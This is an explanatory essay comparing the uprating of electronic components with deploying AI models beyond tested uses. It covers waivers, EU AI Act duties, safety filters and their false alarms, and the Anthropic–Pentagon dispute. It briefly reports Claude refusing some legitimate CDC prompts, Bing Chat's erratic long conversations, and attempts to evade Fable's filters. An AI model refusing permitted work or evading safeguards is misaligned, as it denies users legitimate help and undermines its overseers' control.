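
### Why uprating is possible

Chip makers sell parts in grades rated for different ranges of ambient temperature. IEC's *Process management for avionics* (2018), a guide to uprating, lists the typical ranges.

| Grade | Surrounding temperature |
|---|---|
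| Commercial | 0 to 70 °C |
| Industrial | −40 to 85 °C |
| Automotive | −40 to 125 °C |
| Military | −55 to 125 °C |

Parts of different grades often contain the same die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit. In 1990 Intel told its military customers that it fabricated the silicon for commercial and military products in the same way. The differences came afterwards, mainly in extra inspection and testing. Manufacturers also leave a margin between the specified temperature and the one a part can withstand, partly because this lets them sell more of what they make and test less of it. A commercial chip may therefore work at temperatures well above 70 °C, though its maker doesn't guarantee it.

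Wide-range parts became scarce for commercial reasons. AMD left the military market in 1994 to concentrate on computers and communications. *An Avionics Guide to Uprating of Electronic Parts* (Humphrey, Condra and colleagues, 2000) describes the same withdrawal across the industry.

AI developers also sell one product in several versions, but Anthropic's Fable and Mythos differ in what they block, not in how widely Anthropic has tested them. A model may well be good at tasks its developer never tested, but its results on other tasks are weak evidence that it is.

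### The uprating procedure

The IEC discourages uprating and treats it as an exception for cases with no reasonable alternative. The engineer first has to look for another manufacturer's part, add cooling, redesign the circuit, or ask the customer to accept a lower temperature requirement. The manufacturer may also agree to cover the wider range. If none of this works, the engineer should start from the grade with the widest temperature range on sale, to keep the extension as small as possible.

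An uprated part operates outside its recommended operating conditions but still has to stay within its absolute maximum ratings. The previous edition of IEC's *Process management for avionics* (2013) refers to a default margin of 20 °C below the maximum junction temperature.

An engineer who wants to use a part outside its ratings has to find out how the manufacturer set them. Datasheets don't explain this, so Electronics Cooling advises asking the manufacturer how it develops its ratings, how it defines its terms, and whether the part comes from the same process as other parts.

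The engineer then tests performance over the whole target range, by checking whether the part still meets its datasheet figures, measuring new figures for the wider range, or testing the finished assembly. Another method, stress balancing, gives up some performance so that the part can run in hotter surroundings. Suppose a chip turns 1 W into heat and has a thermal resistance of 50 °C per watt. Its junction reaches 120 °C in air at 70 °C, and would reach 135 °C in air at 85 °C. If the engineer runs the chip more slowly, at 0.7 W, the junction stays at 120 °C in the hotter air. NAVSEA's *Uprating* notes that a part will most likely need derating to meet its requirements at the higher temperature.

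Tests at the two ends of the temperature range aren't enough, because a parameter can peak in between, as in the IEC's example of a Motorola power controller. The IEC also warns that a few outlying parts can invalidate a sample test, and recommends taking parts from a single production lot where possible. If the manufacturer changes the part significantly, the engineer has to repeat the work.

Reliability needs its own assessment, because a part that works correctly at 100 °C today may still fail within a year. Wright, Humphrey and McCluskey (1997), in *Uprating Electronic Components for Use Outside Their Temperature Specification Limits*, separate the risk of poor electrical performance from the risks that the die degrades or the package fails. Some of the evidence may already exist, since manufacturers generally run reliability tests at the same temperatures for every grade. But Mishra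 (2005) warns that uprating can be slow and expensive, with no guarantee that a given part will pass.

The last step is to record what was done and who accepts the risk. The IEC's procedure includes notifying the customer, and the IEC warns that the part's manufacturer will normally withdraw its warranty. NAVSEA holds the equipment maker responsible for safety and performance, not the government or the part's manufacturer.

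### Waivers in space projects

Space projects have a procedure for parts that stay within their ratings but miss the project's stricter derating rules. NASA's *Part Electrical Stress Analysis*, a practice followed on Voyager, Magellan and Galileo, requires every part to either meet the rules or receive a formal project waiver. Planetary missions last for years, but NASA explains that parts run at their full ratings typically last about 10,000 hours, or 14 months, and that halving the stress can double or triple this.

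NASA's *EEE Parts Management and Control Requirements for MSFC Space Flight Hardware* (2012), a standard from the Marshall Space Flight Center, requires the project's approval before anyone uses such a part. For all but the lowest of four grades, the designers must submit an analysis of each part under worst-case conditions. They must also be able to trace any part to its production lot, and any lot to the circuit locations where its parts were installed, so that the project can find every affected assembly if a lot turns out to be bad. A deployer could similarly record which products use which version of a model.

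ECSS in Europe also forbids using its derating requirements to justify upgrading a component's quality level. According to *NASA Standards Update* (Douglas and Majewicz, 2024), NASA's top level requires screening, tests of each lot, and the dissection of sample parts to examine the workmanship, while the lowest accepts commercial parts with no additional screening. Running a commercial part at half its rated voltage reduces the stress on it, but doesn't replace the missing inspections or reveal a badly made lot.

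The US Navy's wider margins for less proven parts are consistent with this rule, because reducing the load on a consumer-grade part doesn't change its grade. Similarly, restricting a poorly documented model to short tasks limits the damage it can do but doesn't show that it is fit for hiring or medicine.

### Qualifying a model for an untested use

The deployer first has to find out why the use falls outside the datasheet. If the developer never tested it, the deployer can try to qualify the model for that use. If the developer has banned the use as a matter of policy, the deployer needs permission or a different model.

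A deployer can test much of what matters from outside, including accuracy on its own cases, the effect of rewording, and differences between groups of users. Other facts are available only to the developer or host.

| What the deployer can't see | Why it matters | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model may have seen the test cases already, or very little material from this field | Test on private or newly written cases |
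| Undisclosed changes to a hosted model | Old results may no longer describe the service | Use a dated version, repeat a fixed set of tests, and get a promise of notice in writing |
| Internal safeguards | A filter may block legitimate work, or the developer may loosen one that the deployer relies on | Count blocked requests and add independent checks |

A deployer that downloads a model's weights avoids undisclosed changes to them, much as an engineer avoids undisclosed changes to a part by buying enough from one lot. The deployer still can't see the data used to train the model.

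A hypothetical bus company receives 6,000 job applications a year, half of them from qualified drivers. It wants a model to check each application for a valid licence and two years' experience. The model's developer has published no tests on job applications but doesn't forbid this use.

The company takes 1,200 past applications at random and has two recruiters reread each one without seeing the model's answer. They find 600 qualified applicants, and the model wrongly rejects none of them. Under the 3/*n* rule, its rate of wrongful rejection is probably below 0.5 per cent, or 15 people a year. But only 60 of the 600 hold foreign licences, so the rate for them could be as high as 5 per cent. To bring that bound down to 0.5 per cent, the company would need 600 qualified applicants with foreign licences, and it would take two years to receive that many.

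The company can also change only the name on an application and see whether the answer changes. This test may expose a bias without access to the training data, but only a bias that somebody thought to look for.

Checking the model's accuracy on past applications corresponds to the uprater's performance test. Reliability is a separate question. A model's weights don't wear out, but its results may change from one run to the next or as new kinds of applicant appear. The company could check for this by running the model alongside its recruiters for three months before any decision depends on it.

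The company could also apply the idea behind stress balancing by giving the model less authority when using it on untested work. The model might pass applicants to the next stage, where someone checks the licence anyway, but only propose rejections for a recruiter to confirm. Recruiters may start confirming its rejections out of habit. The company can check for this by slipping in a few qualified applications marked for rejection and counting how many of those rejections the recruiters overturn.

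NASA's *Qualification of Non-Standard EEE Parts in Spaceflight Applications* makes whoever selects an unusual part responsible for showing that it is acceptable before committing it to a design. A waiver for the bus company could follow the same principle.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Checking drivers' applications for a licence and two years' experience |
| Departure from datasheet | No developer tests on job applications |
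| Alternatives | Web form with required fields; rejected because most applicants send letters |
| Model | Example-1, version of 3 November 2026; prompt and settings attached |
| Evidence | No wrongful rejections among 600 qualified applicants, 60 of them with foreign licences |
| Not known | Training data; developer's filters; performance on handwritten letters |
| Added limits | A recruiter reads every proposed rejection |
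| Expiry | Six months, or any change to the model, prompt or job requirements |
| Accepted by | A named director who doesn't run recruitment |
| Informed | Applicants, recruiters and the developer |

The "Not known" line is the easiest to leave out, but the director needs it most. The expiry date matters too, because a waiver without one can outlast the version the company tested.

NASA can refuse hardware that arrives without the right approvals, but outsiders may never ask to see the bus company's waiver, so the waiver's limits are binding only as far as the director enforces them.

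### When the deployer becomes the provider

A NASA project that grants a waiver mostly puts its own mission at risk, but the bus company would be risking applicants' chances of a job without their agreement. The EU's AI Act sets out who is legally responsible for the system in uses like this.

The Act places its main duties for high-risk AI systems on the provider. As the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* has it, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. What the Act calls a deployer only uses a system. The European Commission's *Article 25* page summarizes how a deployer can turn into a provider:

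- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

The Act lists filtering job applications as a high-risk use. If the bus company bought an ordinary chat assistant and used it to screen applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it changed the assistant's purpose. It might count as a provider even without that article. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a general-purpose model is a building block for an AI system, not a system in itself, so a company that builds its own screening program on such a model fits the definition of a provider from the start.

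As a provider, the company would have to write technical documentation, run a quality management system and assess the AI system's conformity with the Act. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses.

This is close to the uprater's position, since whoever takes the product outside its intended use also takes on the responsibility. But any use beyond the specified temperature calls for uprating, however trivial the equipment, whereas Article 25 depends on the purpose. A deployer can therefore use a model for something wholly untested, such as naming racehorses, without becoming a provider. It can also become a provider while using the model for the kind of text on which the developer reported excellent results.

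Responsibility under the Act is also harder to transfer by contract. activeMind.legal's *Article 25* allows agreements that allocate the obligations differently for rebranded systems, but includes no such allowance for substantial modification.

An uprater can ask a chip maker for technical information, as the IEC recommends, but the chip maker may choose not to share it. The new provider of an AI system has an advantage here, because Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate closely and supply the necessary information, as Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* explains. That information could cover some of what the deployer can't see for itself.

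But under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. There is a fair argument for this, since a company shouldn't have to do paperwork for a use it warned against. But it also gives every developer a reason to include the exclusion, whether or not the model would do the job well. A deployer that goes ahead anyway takes on a provider's duties without the right to the original provider's help.

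A company that builds on a bare model can also seek information through a written agreement with the developer. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88* reproduces the Act's statement that component suppliers should provide information and technical access by such agreements, and Article 25(4) sets out their general responsibilities. A small customer may not get much this way if the developer sells only on standard online terms. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

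The bus company should therefore read the developer's exclusions and ask what documents the developer will supply before paying recruiters to reread 1,200 applications. Even with good test results, the company can't complete the conformity assessment without information that only the developer has.

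## Limits built into the product

The bus company's waiver holds only as long as people respect it, but some electronic parts contain a circuit that enforces the limit. One example is the voltage regulator, a chip that converts a varying supply voltage into a lower, steadier one and turns the difference into heat.

### A chip that limits itself

The LM317L-N is a small regulator for currents up to 100 mA. The table of absolute maximum ratings in its Texas Instruments datasheet lists power dissipation as "Internally Limited", where a transistor's datasheet would give a figure in watts. The chip senses its own current and temperature, limits the current if the load draws too much, and shuts down if the silicon gets too hot.

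The LM317L voltage regulator needs both its current limit and its thermal shutdown. onsemi gives a thermal resistance of 160 °C per watt for its LM317L in the small three-lead package. At that resistance, in air at 25 °C, the junction would reach Texas Instruments' limit of 125 °C at 0.625 W. The LM317L datasheet from Texas Instruments (2004), last revised in December 2024, covers an older and a newer chip. With 35 V across it, the newer chip typically limits the current to 50 mA. That is still 1.75 W, which would heat the junction by 280 °C without the thermal shutdown. A 2N3904 transistor has neither protection, so it keeps passing whatever current the circuit drives through it until it fails.

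The built-in limit varies from part to part, like any other characteristic. At 35 V, the newer chip may limit the current to anywhere between 25 and 150 mA, while the older one typically allows 200 mA. A designer who needs brief pulses of 100 mA at that voltage can't assume that every LM317L will deliver them.

The chip does not enforce every limit in its table. The designer has to keep the difference between input and output voltage within the 40 V maximum. Texas Instruments warns that long exposure to maximum conditions may affect reliability, so the shutdown is meant for accidents, not daily use.

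### What a host can measure

A hosted model can have built-in limits too, because every request passes through software that can count it or stop it.

| Limit | What the software measures | How reliably | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output length | Tokens | Exactly | A long contract doesn't fit, or an answer breaks off |
| Session length | Turns or tokens | Exactly, but the count is a rough guide to trouble | The user loses a harmless conversation |
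| Request rate | Requests per account | Exactly for accounts, poorly for people | A busy customer has to wait |
| Tools and permissions | Whether the account may use a function | Exactly | A legitimate product loses a feature |
| Dangerous subjects | A classifier's estimate | Varies with the subject and with users' efforts to avoid it | A student or nurse gets a refusal or a weaker answer |
| Vetted customers only | Evidence about the applicant | Depends on the check, which can't predict later conduct | A qualified researcher goes without |

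Software rarely miscounts tokens, turns or requests, but a limit on them can still stop harmless work because the count is only a proxy for what the developer is worried about.

People can also get around a per-account rate limit by opening many accounts. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people who try to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, a practice called distillation, often use thousands of fake accounts. If a host allows 100 requests an hour per account, 5,000 accounts can send half a million requests an hour. Limiting each person's requests therefore requires some check on who is behind each account.

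Anthropic also made distillation harder by withholding a function from new API accounts. From September 2026, these accounts could no longer edit the record of a conversation in one particular way. Existing accounts were exempt for now, but the company expects the rule to affect a small number of customers' own software when it applies to everyone. Software can enforce such a rule exactly, but the rule also blocks customers who had an innocent use for the function.

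### Five turns with Bing

Microsoft had to quickly impose a session limit on Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine. Early users were trying the chatbot in February 2023, and Prakash (2023) described long conversations in which its replies read as angry, fearful or confused. In one, after several questions from a user who turned out to be a journalist, it wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry".

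Microsoft capped Bing Chat conversations on 17 February 2023, just over a week after launch, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model. It allowed five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with the context cleared.

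Microsoft suggested that the cap would bother few people, since the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 50 messages make 25 turns, so that figure doesn't show how many conversations a cap of five would interrupt. The notice also gives no rate of bad replies at any conversation length, so readers can't judge whether a cap of five was necessary or merely cautious.

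Within days of user complaints, Microsoft raised Bing's chat limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. By 1 June the limits were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. Microsoft was also improving the model during this time, so the later limits don't prove that the first was too strict.

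The cap was a good emergency measure because Microsoft could apply it to every user on the same day without retraining anything, whereas a component maker can't change equipment it has already sold. But the cap didn't guarantee good behavior, since later tests on other models found that safeguards weakened within six replies.

### Filters and their false alarms

The subject of a request is much harder to measure than its length. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and flags exchanges that appear related to cybersecurity. A separate model then examines the flagged exchanges, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

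The filter got the highest possible score on Anthropic's own set of harmful examples, but such a test doesn't show how a filter performs against people who try to get round it. SC Media reports that the earlier Fable 5's filters blocked every offensive task when nobody tried to evade them. In automated tests that included evasion attempts, about one attempt in twenty succeeded, compared with more than half for Claude Opus 4.8. Most of those tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successes on more realistic ones.

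If dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 99 per cent of them but also blocks 1 per cent of the rest. It blocks 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. If the developer cuts the false alarms by 85 per cent, the filter still blocks about 15 harmless requests for every dangerous one.

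A buyer can't do this calculation for Fable from Anthropic's published figures. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its filters triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes justified interventions, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms. The average also hides large differences between users. Fable 5 at first passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biology laboratory would have triggered the filter throughout the day, while an accountant might never have triggered it.

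Anthropic loosened the biology filter that summer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that blocks fell by about 85 per cent. Anthropic applies that figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Life-science research questions still went to the Opus models, so a virologist would have noticed little improvement.

In September the company announced a 60 per cent improvement in the cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1. It describes this once as a fall in false positives and once as a fall in interventions per session, which are different quantities. Part of the fall came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. A filter with less to block will trigger less often even if it is no more accurate.

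The reductions are given without the baseline rates, which a datasheet needs to include, preferably for each field of work. It also needs to identify who decided that a block was false. To test Fable 5.1 on defensive security work, Anthropic sampled traffic from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. If that model mistook a disguised attack for defence, a correct block would be counted as a false one.

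### One model in two products

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organizations. As before, they are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards than Mythos. Chip makers similarly sell one die in several grades.

The two products have the same weights, so the difference between their scores roughly measures how much the safeguards lower performance. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. For the November versions, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 75.3 and 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific work. That gap is well within the margin of error Anthropic reported for the test in September.

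The size of the gap also depends on what happens when a filter triggers. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic usually had an Opus model finish the task, much as a regulator limits current without shutting off. On one computer-use test, a filter intervention resulted in a score of zero. Deployers need to know which outcome to expect, because their software may handle a weaker answer but not a missing one.

The results table for the November release could easily mislead a Fable customer. One column is headed "Fable 5.2", but small labels show that its two cybersecurity scores and its protein-design score belong to Mythos 5.2. A customer who copied the 76.3 per cent score for one of the cybersecurity tests would have a figure for a product they may not be allowed to buy. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's filters triggered so consistently on such tests that the product performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.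 A Fable datasheet should give the score measured with the filters on.

Access to Mythos depends on who the customer is. A life scientist who passes Anthropic's checks gets safeguards suited to professional research, with the other safeguards still in place. This reduces false alarms for people with good reason to ask about viruses. Restricting access also leaves qualified people out, since Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organizations.

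A check at enrolment can't reveal what an approved customer does six months later. Anthropic therefore keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some companies can't let their data leave their control, so Anthropic is introducing a system that stores it on the customer's own infrastructure and checks it there automatically. The customer then handles any human review unless the parties arrange otherwise. This helps confidentiality, but the customer may end up investigating its own breach.

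Another way to restrict a model is to sell only one of its uses. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Mythos 5 was available inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Customers get the model's help with this work but can't access the model directly, just as the owner of a sealed power supply can't rewire the regulator inside.

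### What downloadable weights give up

Soon after the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a new filter, which blocked the technique behind the controls in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic could suspend and alter the product because customers had never received the weights. A developer that has released weights can't withdraw the copies or add a filter to them.

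Most of the limits in the table above are not included when someone downloads a model. The host's counters for requests and turns are not part of the weights. A filter is usually a separate program, so whoever runs the model can leave it out even if the developer publishes it alongside the model. The developer can vet people before they download, but an approved user can pass on a copy. Training may have made the model inclined to refuse certain requests, but users can change that with further training. Even a recommended temperature or reasoning effort takes effect only if the host applies it, as Azure's customers found when its software ignored their settings.

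Whoever runs the model can restore limits. A hospital running a downloaded model on its own servers can cap sessions, withhold internet access and log every staff request, much as an equipment designer adds a regulator to protect a plain transistor. The developer's datasheet is only advice to the hospital, but the hospital can use its software to make that advice binding on staff. Software can do little, whatever the licence requires, when the person running the model is also the person the limit is meant to restrain.

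### Why purpose is the hard case

Software can enforce a hosted model's limits on length, turns, requests per account, tools and settings almost perfectly. It can enforce a ban on a subject approximately, but with false alarms, which the developer should measure. A ban on a purpose is even harder to enforce because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a query that helps a security professional could be dangerous if it came from an attacker.

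Developers look for something measurable that tends to go with a user's purpose. Fable 5.1 will search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users. People who defend a program usually have its source code, while attackers often don't. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program, and the filter stops them too.

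The datasheet should therefore state both the rule the software applies and its purpose. A deployer can test an entry stating that the service blocks vulnerability searches in compiled programs, passes them to a named older model and notifies the user, whereas it can't test "no offensive use". If the entry also gave a measured false-alarm rate, it would be more informative than the voltage regulator's "Internally Limited".

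Many uses give no such clue. A request to check that a driver's application letter mentions a valid licence and two years' experience could come from a recruiter, or from an applicant who wants to know whether the letter is clear. The host receives the same text from both, although the recruiter's use may be high-risk under the EU's AI Act and the applicant's is not.

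## Limits in contracts and law

A host's software can't distinguish a recruiter from an applicant, but the host's contract can forbid the recruiter's use, and a law can attach duties to that use. Contracts and laws mostly work after a breach, when somebody notices it and can prove it. Component makers also depend on contracts and laws, since they can't see the circuits that use their parts.

### What onsemi disclaims

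On the last page of its 2N3904 datasheet, onsemi disclaims much of what the tables seem to promise. It provides the information "as-is", does not warrant its accuracy or the transistor's suitability for any particular purpose, and reserves the right to change the information or the transistor without notice. It also requires the customer's own experts to validate every operating parameter, not only the typical values, for each application.

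The company also doesn't authorize the use of its parts as critical components of life support systems, or in the highest-risk class of US medical devices or anything implanted in the body. A buyer who puts a 2N3904 in a ventilator has to cover onsemi's losses and legal fees from any claim that this use led to injury or death, even if the claim alleges that onsemi designed or made the part negligently.

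A patient can still sue onsemi, but the indemnity makes the company that built the ventilator pay, provided that company still has the money. onsemi doesn't have to prevent the use or even know about it, because the clause matters only once somebody makes a claim.

### When a figure becomes a warranty

A seller can't always promise a figure on one page and disclaim it on another. In the United States, this depends mainly on the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law whose article on sales of goods every state except Louisiana has adopted. Under section 2-313, a seller gives an express warranty by stating a fact about the goods or describing them, if the statement or description becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, but opinion and praise don't create a warranty. The official comment on the section mentions technical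 specifications as a way to describe goods more exactly than ordinary language can.

Under Section 2-316, a court must read a seller's promise and a disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can, and if it can't, the promise prevails. Sellers can exclude implied warranties much more easily, usually with the words "as is". Implied warranties are promises that the law adds to a sale, such as the promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose.

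*Consolidated Data Terminals v. Applied Digital Data Systems*, a 1983 federal appeals case, concerned a specification of this kind. Applied Digital's specifications said that one model of its computer terminals could exchange data at 19,200 baud, but the terminals didn't work properly at that speed. The court held that the general disclaimer of warranties in the company's sales terms couldn't cancel so specific a statement.

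A minimum gain of 100 at 10 mA and 1 V is just as specific. If a batch of 2N3904s had a gain of only 60 under those conditions, the buyer would have a good argument despite the words "as-is". onsemi could reply that it had disclaimed the accuracy of the datasheet, which goes further than an ordinary disclaimer. The buyer would have a much weaker argument over a typical value, which onsemi doesn't guarantee.

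In either case the buyer has to show that the part missed the figure under the stated test conditions, so a figure without conditions is hard to interpret and to enforce. The seller may also argue that the buyer exceeded a maximum rating, which many manufacturers would treat as voiding the warranty if they could prove it.

A buyer who wins may not recover much. Section 2-719 lets a seller limit the remedy to repair, replacement or a refund, and exclude liability for losses the defect causes unless the exclusion would be unconscionable. A defect in a 2N3904, a transistor that costs a few cents, may force an equipment recall that costs millions. If the seller owes only a replacement, the equipment maker bears nearly all of that loss.

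### Derating as a contract duty

A customer that wants a stricter limit than the manufacturer's can write it into its contract. NASA notes that its contracts and those of the Defense Department generally require suppliers to follow a derating policy.

Suppose a NASA contractor runs a 2N3904 transistor at 35 V. That is within onsemi's 40 V limit, and the transistor may work for years. But NASA's usual load ratio of 75 per cent allows only 30 V, so a contractor bound by that ratio is in breach unless it has a waiver. NASA can prove the breach from the circuit diagram, before anything has failed and without showing any loss.

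A company that buys an AI service could use the same method. Its contract might require the supplier's agent to stop for a human check after every 50 actions, and require the supplier to share the logs. The company could then count the actions in the logs, which is far easier than proving that an agent was "unsafe".

### AI service terms and licences

A hosted model is more like a service than a sale of goods, so the Uniform Commercial Code's rules on warranties may not apply to it, although courts have often applied them to packaged software. Under ordinary contract law, a developer must still keep the promises in its contract. Business contracts usually state that the written agreement is complete, which makes it hard for a deployer to rely on a score in a system card. A deployer who needs the score should attach the datasheet to the contract, including the test conditions and a remedy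 if the model falls short of the score.

Standard terms give the customer much less. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI told users not to treat the model's output as their sole source of truth, and capped its own liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Business terms often set the cap at 12 months' fees. If a company pays $20,000 a year for a model and a breach of contract costs it $2 million, such a cap limits its recovery to 1 per cent of the loss.

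Some developers accept responsibility for a particular risk under stated conditions. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its AI assistants if they used the filters built into the products. This resembles a datasheet performance figure that holds only within the recommended operating conditions. Customers have a reason to keep the filters on, because they lose the protection if they switch them off.

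Usage policies put the obligations on the customer. When the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can check its own logs and suspend an account the same day, usually without going to court. The customer may have little chance to argue that the developer misunderstood its purpose.

The developer of a downloadable model has to use a licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use the software for. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 prohibits a list of uses. If a user breaches the licence, Meta can end it, and the user then has to delete the model. But Meta has no logs of what happens on other people's computers, so it would have to learn of the breach from the user's product, a whistleblower or a lawsuit.

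The licence may not bind everyone who has a copy. Software licences usually depend on copyright, and it is doubtful whether copyright covers weights, since a computer calculates them. Without copyright, Meta would have to rely on its agreement with the person who accepted the licence. Someone who obtained the weights from that person may not have accepted any terms.

### The dispute over military uses of Claude

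The largest test of a usage policy so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described the policy as "a purely contractual limit" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't enforce the policy technically, and it couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

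In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. It refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

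Anthropic said it banned the use of its AI in autonomous weapons because AI wasn't yet reliable enough, and in domestic mass surveillance because such surveillance violated fundamental rights. Better test results could resolve the first concern but not the second. Anthropic also said it didn't claim to make military decisions, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department call the company in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the bans. A spacecraft designer can get a waiver long before launch, but a commander mid-operation may not be able to wait for a supplier's approval. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise argued that a supplier of essential AI creates operational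 uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses.

At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers also argued that the department couldn't evaluate AI models as it would a physical device because the models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged new version. The unrebutted evidence was that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had it, and that cloud providers and the department tested each new model before using it. Lin also noted that, the day after the designation, Michael had told Anthropic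 they were "very close" to an agreement.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The judges also held that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

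The majority pointed out that Anthropic also builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Claude can refuse without any action by Anthropic at the time, so the company's inability to reach a deployed model doesn't remove the risk. Lin's order describes one such incident from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the CDC, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

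A datasheet could have helped with that part of the disagreement by listing how often the model refused tasks like the department's. The department could then have repeated the test before relying on the model. No measurement would have settled whether the two bans were acceptable.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

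Even under Lin's ruling, the department can still choose another supplier. A usage restriction therefore binds a powerful customer only if the customer agrees to it. If the customer doesn't agree, the developer can refuse the sale, and the two courts disagreed about how far the government may go in response.

### Europe's mandatory instructions

A law can impose limits on companies that would never have agreed to them. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires every high-risk AI system to come with instructions for use, which are close to a datasheet.

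| Article 13 requires information on | Nearest part of a component datasheet |
|---|---|
| The provider's identity and contact details | Manufacturer's name |
| Accuracy, the measure used, and circumstances that may affect it | Characteristics and test conditions |
| Intended purpose and, where appropriate, input data | Recommended operating conditions |
| Foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may create risks | Maximum ratings and warnings |
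| Changes the provider has planned in advance | Change notice |
| Human oversight, computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | Application notes |

The provider must also report, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. A single accuracy figure for the bus company's screening model would then not be enough if the model did worse on applicants with foreign licences.

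Article 26 requires deployers to take technical and organizational measures to follow the instructions. They must also assign oversight to competent people, check that the input data they control suits the system's purpose, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If following the instructions may still create a serious risk, the deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A breach by either party can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

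Ignoring the instructions of a high-risk AI system will be illegal even if nobody comes to harm, whereas running a 2N3904 at 50 V isn't illegal in itself. The bus company would probably count as the provider under Article 25 and would then have to write the instructions that Article 26 obliges it to follow.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes to the Act, none of them to the wording of Article 13 or Article 26.

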